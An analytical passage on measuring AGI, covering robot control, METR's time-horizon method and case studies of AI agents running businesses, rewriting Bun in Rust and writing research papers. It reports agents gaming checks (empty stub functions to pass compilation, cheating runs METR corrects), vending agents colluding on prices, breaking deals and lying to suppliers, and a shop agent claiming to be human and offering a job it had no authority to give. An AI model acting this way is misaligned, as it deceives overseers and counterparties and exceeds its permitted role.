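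Lack of touch is the cause most closely tied to the robot's body. People use touch to correct their grip within tens of milliseconds, and many robots have no comparable sense. *The Missing Touch* (2026) compares two copies of π0.5 trained to roll a peg. One copy learned from recordings by operators who could feel how the peg touched the robot's fingers, and the other from recordings by operators who could not. The first copy needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, and the second needed 19. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that poor sensors can leave a robot with poor skills by limiting the people who teach it, which complicates the teleoperation test.

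The language models tested in *Claude plays robotics*, a study by Anthropic (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), were also too slow to control a legged robot's joints in real time. The study estimated that this would take about 83 commands per second, and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Slowness wasn't the only problem, because the researchers paused the simulator while each model was thinking and still no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up even once.

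Touch is the only one of these causes that is clearly a limitation of the body. Faster chips would help with speed without any change to the robot's body. The lack of data and the difficulty of contact leave a system without a skill that a person can use when controlling the same arm.

### Planning apart from movement

Controlling a robot requires at least two abilities, deciding what to do next and carrying it out precisely. Many companies use a language model to choose the steps and a vision-language-action (VLA) model to produce the movements. A failure in planning is much harder to dismiss as a hardware problem than a failure in movement, because planning is clearly a cognitive ability.

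*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planning separately by using a wheeled robot with no arms. A language model could make it drive, turn, take photos, consult a map and send messages. The six tasks were all parts of delivering butter in an office, such as finding a package by the door or working out which bag needed refrigeration. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people who had not been told the tasks or the building's layout beforehand also steered the robot, using the same tools.

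The people averaged 95% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. GPT-5 scored 30%. The models' weaknesses had little to do with the robot's hardware. In one task, the robot arrived at a person's desk after the person had moved. Every human operator noticed and asked where the person was, but no model did so in any attempt. In another, the robot had to wait until somebody confirmed they had taken the butter. Grok 4 announced the delivery in a message and returned to its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 turned back and forth to get a better view of a bag until it became disoriented and gave up.

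A version of Gemini that Google adapted for robots scored 27%, worse than the general model, so extra training on physical reasoning didn't help here. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But the experiment shows that a robot's poor score can come from weakness in abilities the cognitive batteries are supposed to cover, such as spatial reasoning and understanding other people. A physical test can reveal such failures when questions on a screen don't.

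Other systems plan well but move poorly. When Berman and colleagues had language models control every movement of a simulated arm, no model completed more than 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. The models did far better when they supervised a VLA that supplied the movements. Still, the pair usually did worse than the VLA alone, because the supervisor overrode good movements as well as bad ones. The best supervisors nearly matched the VLA alone, and they improved on its results only in tasks it couldn't do by itself.

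An intermediate option is for the model to write a program for the robot, but this also depends on how much people have prepared. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, researchers from Nvidia and several American universities found that none of twelve leading models matched the reliability of human-written robot programs in a single attempt. Giving the models more computing time narrowed the gap.

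### Familiar and unfamiliar settings

A robot that has practised in one kitchen may fail in another, even though its body hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues measured this in simulation by moving a tub of cream cheese. The software did well when the tub was near its usual place, but its success rate fell to 22.9% when they moved the tub 15 centimetres or more. When people shared control with the same software, the success rate stayed above 93%.

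The same weakness affects whole benchmarks. Several VLAs exceeded 90% on LIBERO, a popular simulated suite, but fell to around 50% on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, positions and instructions. Much of a high score on the original suite depended on the scene staying the same, so it was a weaker measure of skill than it seemed.

There is less evidence from real homes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts robots' success rate on household tasks at only 12%, though they excel in controlled environments. Rivière and Denain judged that robots had made real progress on two chores, folding laundry and tidying bedrooms. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes and says the model can tidy unfamiliar homes almost as well as a version trained in them, though often not on the first attempt. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company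 is reporting on its own product, but its tests do measure the relevant ability, which is working in unfamiliar homes.

For most other chores, Rivière and Denain found no test of whether a robot's skill carries over to a new place. They put cooking at the "early research stage" because robots had grilled meat and made sandwiches, but none had attempted a whole pasta dish or learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations. In February 2026, robots were still far from being the competent cook Gary Marcus had in mind in 2022.

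Some robots can reliably fold the same kind of item many times. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, and the company's robot folded over 200,000 towels in a three-month deployment at Monster Laundry. Yet the same review found no robot in commercial use that could fold the ordinary mix of clothes in a family's basket. Robots would therefore get nearly full marks on a test of folding napkins, but not on a test of folding a stranger's laundry.

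Small tests add another uncertainty. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers and found that most gave each robot model between 10 and 20 attempts per condition, without margins of error. He also notes that RoboArena and RoboChallenge, which rank models on real robots, don't report how uncertain their rankings are. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* cites the expense of such tests as one reason it remains hard to say which robot software is best. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gaps between software and human operators are often large enough to be meaningful even in small tests.

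### What driverless cars show

Driving is the clearest case of a physical skill moving from the laboratory to wide use. It is also an unusually simple case of a machine lacking an ability rather than a body. Ordinary cars pass the teleoperation test every day, since a person inside can drive them well with the existing controls. The wheels, brakes and steering have been good enough for as long as engineers have tried to automate driving, and the missing part has been the ability to drive. The cameras and other sensors added to automated cars matter, but people can drive using their eyes and a few mirrors.

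Rivière and Denain report that self-driving cars are now in widespread use and that mining companies run thousands of driverless trucks. Driving is easier to automate than housework because a car has only a few controls and its main task is to avoid touching things, while a domestic robot has to handle objects constantly.

Robotaxis work only within chosen areas, and in some places people monitor them. A company can start with wide streets and good weather and expand when it is ready, whereas a person with a driving licence can rent a car in a town they have never visited and drive it there. An AGI test on streets the company chose would measure a useful product, but picking the streets at random would come closer to measuring general driving skill.

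Deployment figures can also hide human work. Loki Robotics, for example, reported that its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that many unusual situations needed a remote operator. If a person takes over whenever something unexpected happens, the record shows that the service is reliable but provides much less evidence about what the software can do on its own.

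### Whether progress will make the exclusion unimportant

People who leave physical tasks out can accept all of this and still argue that the gap will soon close, and there is evidence for that. Benjie Holson, who devised the household challenges that Physical Intelligence attempted, told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. He added that roboticists have repeatedly had a long way to go after the first demonstrations. Anthropic tested its own model, Claude Opus 4.7, and found that it finished four robot tasks alone in under ten minutes. A team of people with Claude's help had needed 181 minutes, and a team without it had needed 361.

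The most striking results come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects them, mostly from preprints, without reproducing the experiments. On RoboDojo, a simulated suite, an earlier general model succeeded in 0.88% of attempts. Astra reached 22.48% with the same controls, more than any of the 40 publicly listed robot models at the time, though it had a written recipe for each task. On LIBERO-PRO, a system that combined Astra with π0.5 and other tools reached 94%.

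These numbers are evidence against the view that a machine can learn to handle objects only through long physical practice. Astra had no special training for the tasks, and in several of the tests it sent movement commands to the arm without a VLA in between. General understanding seems to have been part of what robots lacked.

Scores are lower on broader tests. Astra completed 19.0% of tasks on RobotWorld, which ranges from tabletops to outdoor scenes, and none of the 11 RobotWorld tasks that involve walking or similar movement. It completed 23.2% on RoboQuest, where a robot has to explore a kitchen to find what it needs. Many of the high scores also come from simulations that pause until the model responds. In RT-Safe, a test of eight models on simulated city routes, 19.8% of runs on the hard routes were both successful and safe when the simulation paused, compared with 0.7% when it kept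 running. On one real robot arm, leading models spent about 30 minutes on tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds. Time limits inside a simulation can also greatly reduce scores. One system's success rate on RoboDojo fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when researchers applied the suite's normal limit, because 97 of its 99 successes had come too late.

The results suggest that general models are improving quickly at choosing and correcting a robot's actions, at least in simulation and without time pressure. Hardly anyone has measured whether robots can do chores in an unfamiliar home at a useful speed, so the results can't yet be used to predict when they will.

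A better version of the reply, which doesn't depend on a date, is that physical skill now comes along with general reasoning. If so, a cognitive score might predict how well a system would control a robot, and a battery could leave out physical tasks because they would add no information. The early evidence is against this. On HumanCLAW, which tests simulated humanoids in houses, the best of nine models found the target object in 64.9% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 16.8%, even though it could use ready-made skills for walking and climbing stairs. It failed mainly because it lost track of its own body. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* also cites a study in which scores on common tests of physical reasoning did not track how well models controlled robots. Evaluators could check that single study's result by giving a range of systems a full cognitive battery and then having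 each one control the same unfamiliar robot.

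## Why few test tasks last longer than a day

Hardly anyone tests systems on three-week software projects, although doing so requires no robot. Even METR, the source of the time-horizon figures, based its original results mostly on tasks that took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its progress report (METR, 2026). A day here means an eight-hour working day, so a 40-hour task is one week of work and a 160-hour task is four weeks.

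### What a long test costs

The largest expense is the human baseline. If an evaluator wants two skilled people to complete each of 50 eight-hour tasks, the baseline takes 800 hours of work. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed for skilled labour in AI research, that costs $120,000. Four-week tasks would take 16,000 hours and cost $2.4 million. Failed attempts add to the cost because METR averages only the times of people who succeed, so a contractor who gives up after three weeks costs $18,000 without supplying a completion time.

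Evaluators therefore often guess how long a task would take a person. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked. Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by then, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest tasks most often have guessed times.

Long projects are also hard to grade. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but two good engineers asked to redesign a hospital's booking system would build different things, and a judge might need days to compare them. Automatic checks are faster but can overrate the work. METR found that AI agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

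One alternative is to measure how much a system improves something, instead of whether it passes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. In the first trial, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and METR estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. This method doesn't need a single right answer, but it still needs a human baseline. METR had to use two interviews and an AI model's guess to estimate what earlier improvements had cost people, and it stressed that the result was very uncertain.

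The test environment has to stay the same for everyone who attempts the task. That is hard over several weeks because websites change and software libraries get updates, so a model tested in June may face a different problem from the person who did the task in January. An evaluator can freeze the environment in a sealed copy, but this also removes the changes that people on real projects have to handle. Crashes are also worse in long runs, since one in the thirtieth hour can waste thirty hours of work. METR could in theory finish its roughly 1,000 runs for a model in about a day, but restarts, repairs and checks make it take at least one or two weeks.

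Finally, a few long tasks provide very little statistical evidence, even if a system attempts each one many times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore provides less information than adding a new one. If a system could always complete one in eight four-week projects and never the rest, an evaluator who picked five at random would have about a 51% chance of seeing it fail all of them, however many times it tried.

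### What short tasks leave out

Short tasks test little of what people learn during a project. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that a new employee or a freelancer could finish a two-hour task in two hours. Somebody who has worked on the same software for a year knows why a strange line of code is there and which warnings to ignore. People gain this kind of knowledge during a three-week project too, and they need it for the third week's work.

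A language model today can use such knowledge while it is in the context window, which is the text and other input the model can take in at once, but using it doesn't change the model. Developers therefore put entire codebases and records of earlier work into the window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because working memory compensates for weak long-term storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

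They object that the workaround is inefficient, takes a lot of computing power, and can overload the model's attention. Suppose a client mentions on the first morning that all the dates in its records are in American order. A person remembers this from then on, but a model needs the remark in its input whenever it handles a date, and has to pick it out from everything that has accumulated since. They expect the workaround to fail over days or weeks, and suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, as it gains experience.

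A model could keep notes, as people do, and search them instead of rereading them all. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a search retrieves facts but does not amount to learning from experience. They may be right, but good notes might still be enough for many projects, and their paper does not test this on a project lasting weeks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of more than two hours despite scoring zero for memory storage. Tasks of a few hours evidently don't need lasting memory, so success on them can't show whether a system has enough of it for longer work.

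The goal also rarely changes partway through a short test. In a three-week project, a client may decide in the second week to drop the feature that the system spent the first week building. The system then has to work out which parts of its work are still useful and discard the rest, including work it did well.

The ability to recover from one's own errors also takes time to show. A poor design decision may cause no trouble until ten days later, when a lot of other work depends on it. The system then has to notice the problem, trace it to that decision, and repair everything built on it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing" and that few involve efficient use of a limited resource.

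None of METR's original tasks involved other agents either, so a system never had to wait for anyone. In an office, an engineer may wait three days for a colleague's approval, work on something else in the meantime, send a reminder and then pick up where they left off. A measure based on hours of work can leave this out. Ten hours of work spread over three weeks would count as a ten-hour task, even though the engineer has to keep track of it for three weeks.

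METR's benchmark results give a rough upper limit on what an AI system could do in an office, because a system that fails a tidy, self-contained task will usually fail a messier version of it. They don't show how far below that limit the system would fall. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

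### AGI relative to a time limit

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes making duration part of the definition of AGI. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at tasks such as answering trivia questions, recognising objects and saying what happens if you push a string. A one-month AGI would have to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks that take a month, such as original research.

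Classifying AGI by the length of the tasks it can do replaces a yes-or-no question with a scale, which makes the gap in existing batteries easy to describe. The longest timed task in *A Definition of AGI* is watching a film. A system with a perfect score might therefore be an AGI for tasks of minutes or a few hours, but the score would be little evidence of whether it was a one-month AGI.

Ngo's definition doesn't list the tasks or say what share of them counts as "most". Levels of AGI has the same problem. The time limit also ignores what the expert learned beforehand. A leading physicist might need only a second to answer a question that would take a newcomer a month of study, so the same question could count as a one-second task or a one-month task. METR partly addresses this by hiring people who have relevant skills but don't know the particular project.

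A system needs to do far less to reach a 16-hour time horizon than to count as a 16-hour AGI. METR's figure refers mainly to software tasks, on which the system succeeds half the time, whereas Ngo requires it to beat most experts across most cognitive tasks. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical program, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making real coffee at only about two minutes.

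Length doesn't always predict difficulty, either. According to the same note, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success rate on them, though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. The note's author did not know why.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which has five main steps:

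1. METR collects tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who took four and nine hours, that is the square root of 4 × 9, or six hours.
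3. It connects an AI model to software that lets the model use tools and act repeatedly, then runs it six times on each task.
4. Programs and people look for runs in which the model got a good score by cheating, and reviewers correct those scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

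The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success declines. If *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. If *k* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure. The horizon measures how hard a task the system can do, and not how long it works, since agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people.

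METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take at least eight hours, up from 14 (METR, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or longer, so any evidence the suite provides about projects of several days comes from about 2% of its tasks.

Measured horizons reached that limit within months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could have been barely better than its predecessor or capable of more than a week's work. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

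METR has also warned about errors in the human times. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The correction might raise the 80% horizons by about 20%.

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady doublings can hide periods of easier and harder progress, and nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond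 the longest tasks in the suite.

In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a program can check may therefore be a poor guide to how well models would do on projects that depend on judgement.

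### From 16 hours to four weeks

The calculation below estimates how likely a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours is to complete a one-week or four-week project. It is only an illustration, because METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound and the real horizon could be longer.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. With a half-life of 16 hours, the agent has a 4.2% risk of failing in each hour, and its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 2^(−*t*/16). That gives an 18% chance of completing a 40-hour project and about a 0.1% chance of completing a 160-hour one.

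METR's logistic curve gives a different answer. Setting its steepness, *k*, requires a second point, and the illustration uses an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. This makes *k* equal to ln 4 / ln(16/3.1), or about 0.84.

| Length of the project | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 84% | 76% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (one week) | 18% | 32% |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 0.1% | 12.5% |

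The two models' forecasts match for 16-hour tasks but differ by a factor of more than 100 for four-week tasks. A small change in the second point matters much less than the choice of model. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, which would lower the logistic forecasts to 29% for one-week tasks and 9% for four-week tasks.

At first sight, the data favour the logistic curve. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at 5.2 hours, longer than either 3.1 or four hours. Success on real work also seems to decline more slowly than Ord's model predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. A constant failure rate would imply roughly 21% for the longer group.

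A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Even if a system has a constant failure rate on each task, that rate may vary between tasks. As projects get longer, the hard ones fail first and the easy ones keep the average success rate up. The logistic curve's 12.5% could then mean that the system reliably completes one in eight four-week projects and never completes the others, so a company with one of the others would gain nothing by trying again.

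But the decline could also look slower than it is because errors in the human times flatten the curve. Correcting them with METR's central estimates lowers the 50% horizon from 16 hours to 11.2 and raises the 80% horizon from 3.1 hours to 3.7. A constant failure rate with a half-life of 11.2 hours would give an 80% horizon of 3.6 hours, almost exactly the corrected figure. METR is very unsure of these corrections, but they are large enough to remove most of the evidence against Ord's model.

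With the corrected figures, the two models never differ by more than two percentage points on tasks between one and 16 hours long. An evaluator would need thousands of independent tasks near the top of that range to tell them apart. For a four-week project, however, the logistic curve predicts a success rate of about 3.4%, nearly 700 times the 0.005% or so predicted by the constant failure rate. Short tasks therefore cannot stand in for long ones, because two models can fit the short results equally well and still give very different predictions for long projects.

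### Splitting long work into short tasks

Some long projects can clearly be divided into short tasks, as companies often do with people's work, so a system could complete them without ever doing a four-week task. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could solve them in parallel. The same goes for searching a huge pile of documents for one fact.

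Splitting a project doesn't by itself make success more likely, though. At the constant failure rate with a half-life of 16 hours, a system has an 84% chance of completing each four-hour part of a 160-hour project, but only a 0.1% chance of completing all 40 parts. To have a 50% chance of finishing the project, it would need a 98.3% chance of completing each part. METR doesn't report horizons for success rates as high as 99%, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

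Splitting a project into parts is powerful because each part can be checked before the next one starts. If a perfect checker tests each part and the system gets up to three independent attempts at each, the chance of completing a part rises to 99.6% and the chance of completing the project rises to 85%.

Both assumptions are hard to meet. Some parts of a project have no reliable check, such as deciding which features a customer will want. Repeated attempts are also not always independent. For example, GPT-5 consistently failed a third of the tasks that were about as long as its time horizon. If the system could never complete one part in 20, however often it tried, a project with 40 parts would have only a 13% chance of containing no such part.

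The parts also have to be separable. Whoever divides the work must know in advance what each part should produce and be able to pass on everything the next part needs in a short note. Translating 200 contracts meets this condition fairly well if somebody first sets a list of terms. Repairing a complex system often doesn't meet it. In METR's example of a typical task lasting several hours, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

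When a long project is split into short tasks, someone still has to make the plan, notice when it no longer works and combine the results, and that work lasts as long as the project. A system that manages the project itself is still doing a long task, while one that leaves the management to a person has only shown that it can do the short parts. A fair test could therefore let a system divide a three-week project in any way, use any number of copies of itself and check its own work, provided the evaluator graded the finished project.

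## What AI agents have done in long and unsupervised work

The closest things to a test of long, unsupervised work are a few cases in which AI agents did freelance jobs, ran small businesses, translated a large program into another programming language, or tried to write research papers. Humans helped much more in some cases than in others, so readers need to know how much help an agent had before they treat its success as evidence of autonomy.

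### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. One is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover the client supplied. Another is a new version of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, so most took longer than a working day.

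An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work by itself. Trained evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Decoder and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

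Better models explain only part of the increase, because the agents also had better working conditions in the later round. Each had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that reviewed its work as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety also raised the budget for Fable 5 to $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run and most of its projects would otherwise have reached the $50 limit.

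Agents often can't tell whether their work is good enough. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge also missed faults. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. Judging the work requires opening and inspecting it in professional software, a skill that the agents doing the projects also lack.

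The agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed for a project, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons for this work. Models could finish some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects, too few to rule out a gentle decline in success on longer projects, but a steep decline like the one METR sees in software tasks should have been visible.

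AI failed at least 97% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, also published in October 2025, had much more favourable results. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in the quality of what they delivered.

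Mazeika and colleagues attribute the contrast to the size of the tasks. They write that GDPval covers specific kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, whereas their own Remote Labor Index covers whole projects. A model might write a good script for the tree-care advertisement and still be unable to draw the figures, animate them and match them to the voiceover. But the two benchmarks also cover different kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index has a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, at which language models are weaker than at writing, so task size can't account for the whole difference.

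Even the Remote Labor Index is easier than working for a client. It excludes projects that required contact with people, and the requirements don't change partway through. The freelancer who had done each job supplied a brief and files containing everything needed. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) judge the tasks in both benchmarks to be well defined and relatively self-contained, and conclude that high scores would not mean that AI could do whole digital jobs.

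### Running a shop

Ajeya Cotra gave managing a profitable vending machine as her example of something useful that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has tested this in simulation and in real offices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulated version, in which an agent runs a vending business alone for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, and deals with delays and with suppliers who try to take advantage of it. It has to keep a consistent plan across many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The score is an average over five runs.

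In a round of a vending simulation published in July 2026, three models ran competing machines on the same street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three keep to a minimum price, but soon undercut it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

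The balance shows that current models can keep a simple business going for a long time, but not that an owner could leave a model in charge, because the score counts only money. A real shopkeeper who lied to suppliers would risk losing them, and competitors who agree on a minimum price usually break the law by making the agreement, whether or not they keep to it.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom for about a month. It lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

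In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. The agent now had software for tracking customers, could see what it had paid for each item, and could compare suppliers in a web browser. One of the most effective changes was a simple requirement to check prices and delivery dates before quoting them, which made the agent's offers less generous but more realistic. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

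Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Splitting long work into parts and checking each one is therefore less reliable in practice when the checker is built from the same model, since it will tend to miss the same mistakes.

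Most of the remaining failures came from the agents believing or trying to please whoever was asking. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. According to Futurism, when Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system, the agent received $1,000 and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

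People therefore did much of the work, including physical jobs such as delivering goods and stacking shelves. They also approved purchases, because the agent could not pay, and rescued it from bad deals. A robot able to stack shelves would have taken over only the physical work.

### Moving Bun to a new language

In the most impressive long project, AI agents translated the whole of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

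Bun's original Zig code had 535,496 lines. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express its patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. At peak, about 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked in parallel. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth applied their corrections. The first full translation didn't work at all. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests.

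Those tests made the project possible. Bun's test suite makes more than a million individual checks, and because it is written in a third language, it worked on the Rust version without changes. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform, with none deleted or skipped.

He also watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong. Minutes into the full translation, they began to interfere with each other's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to make everything compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.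 Without him, the agents might have continued for much longer, although the tests would eventually have exposed the empty functions.

The translation passed the tests but still broke some things that had worked before. Sumner lists 19 of these known regressions and says the team has fixed them all. Several came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one, a necessary step was inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust removes from the finished product, so the fault appeared only in the version users received.

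Sumner estimates that the job would have taken about a year for three engineers who knew the code. Assuming 2,000 working hours each and METR's rate of $150 an hour, their time would cost $900,000, compared with about $165,000 for using the model. But nobody measured the human time, and the $165,000 leaves out Sumner's own work. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025. There is some outside evidence that the result works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the new version of Bun was already running on a very large number of computers.

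### Writing research papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents problems with no test suite. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is suited to. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public, and the researchers who had spent months on each question could judge the agents' work.

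Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate credit for running experiments. People intervened three times, to repair a fault in the supporting software, extend the original deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable version of each paper. None of these interventions concerned the research itself.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors. But the original researchers gave the papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

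The agents began with sensible ideas, close to the ones the researchers had first tried, but gave them up too quickly. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways of detecting a change in the data, saw them fail in small experiments, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also forgot instructions as the days passed, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

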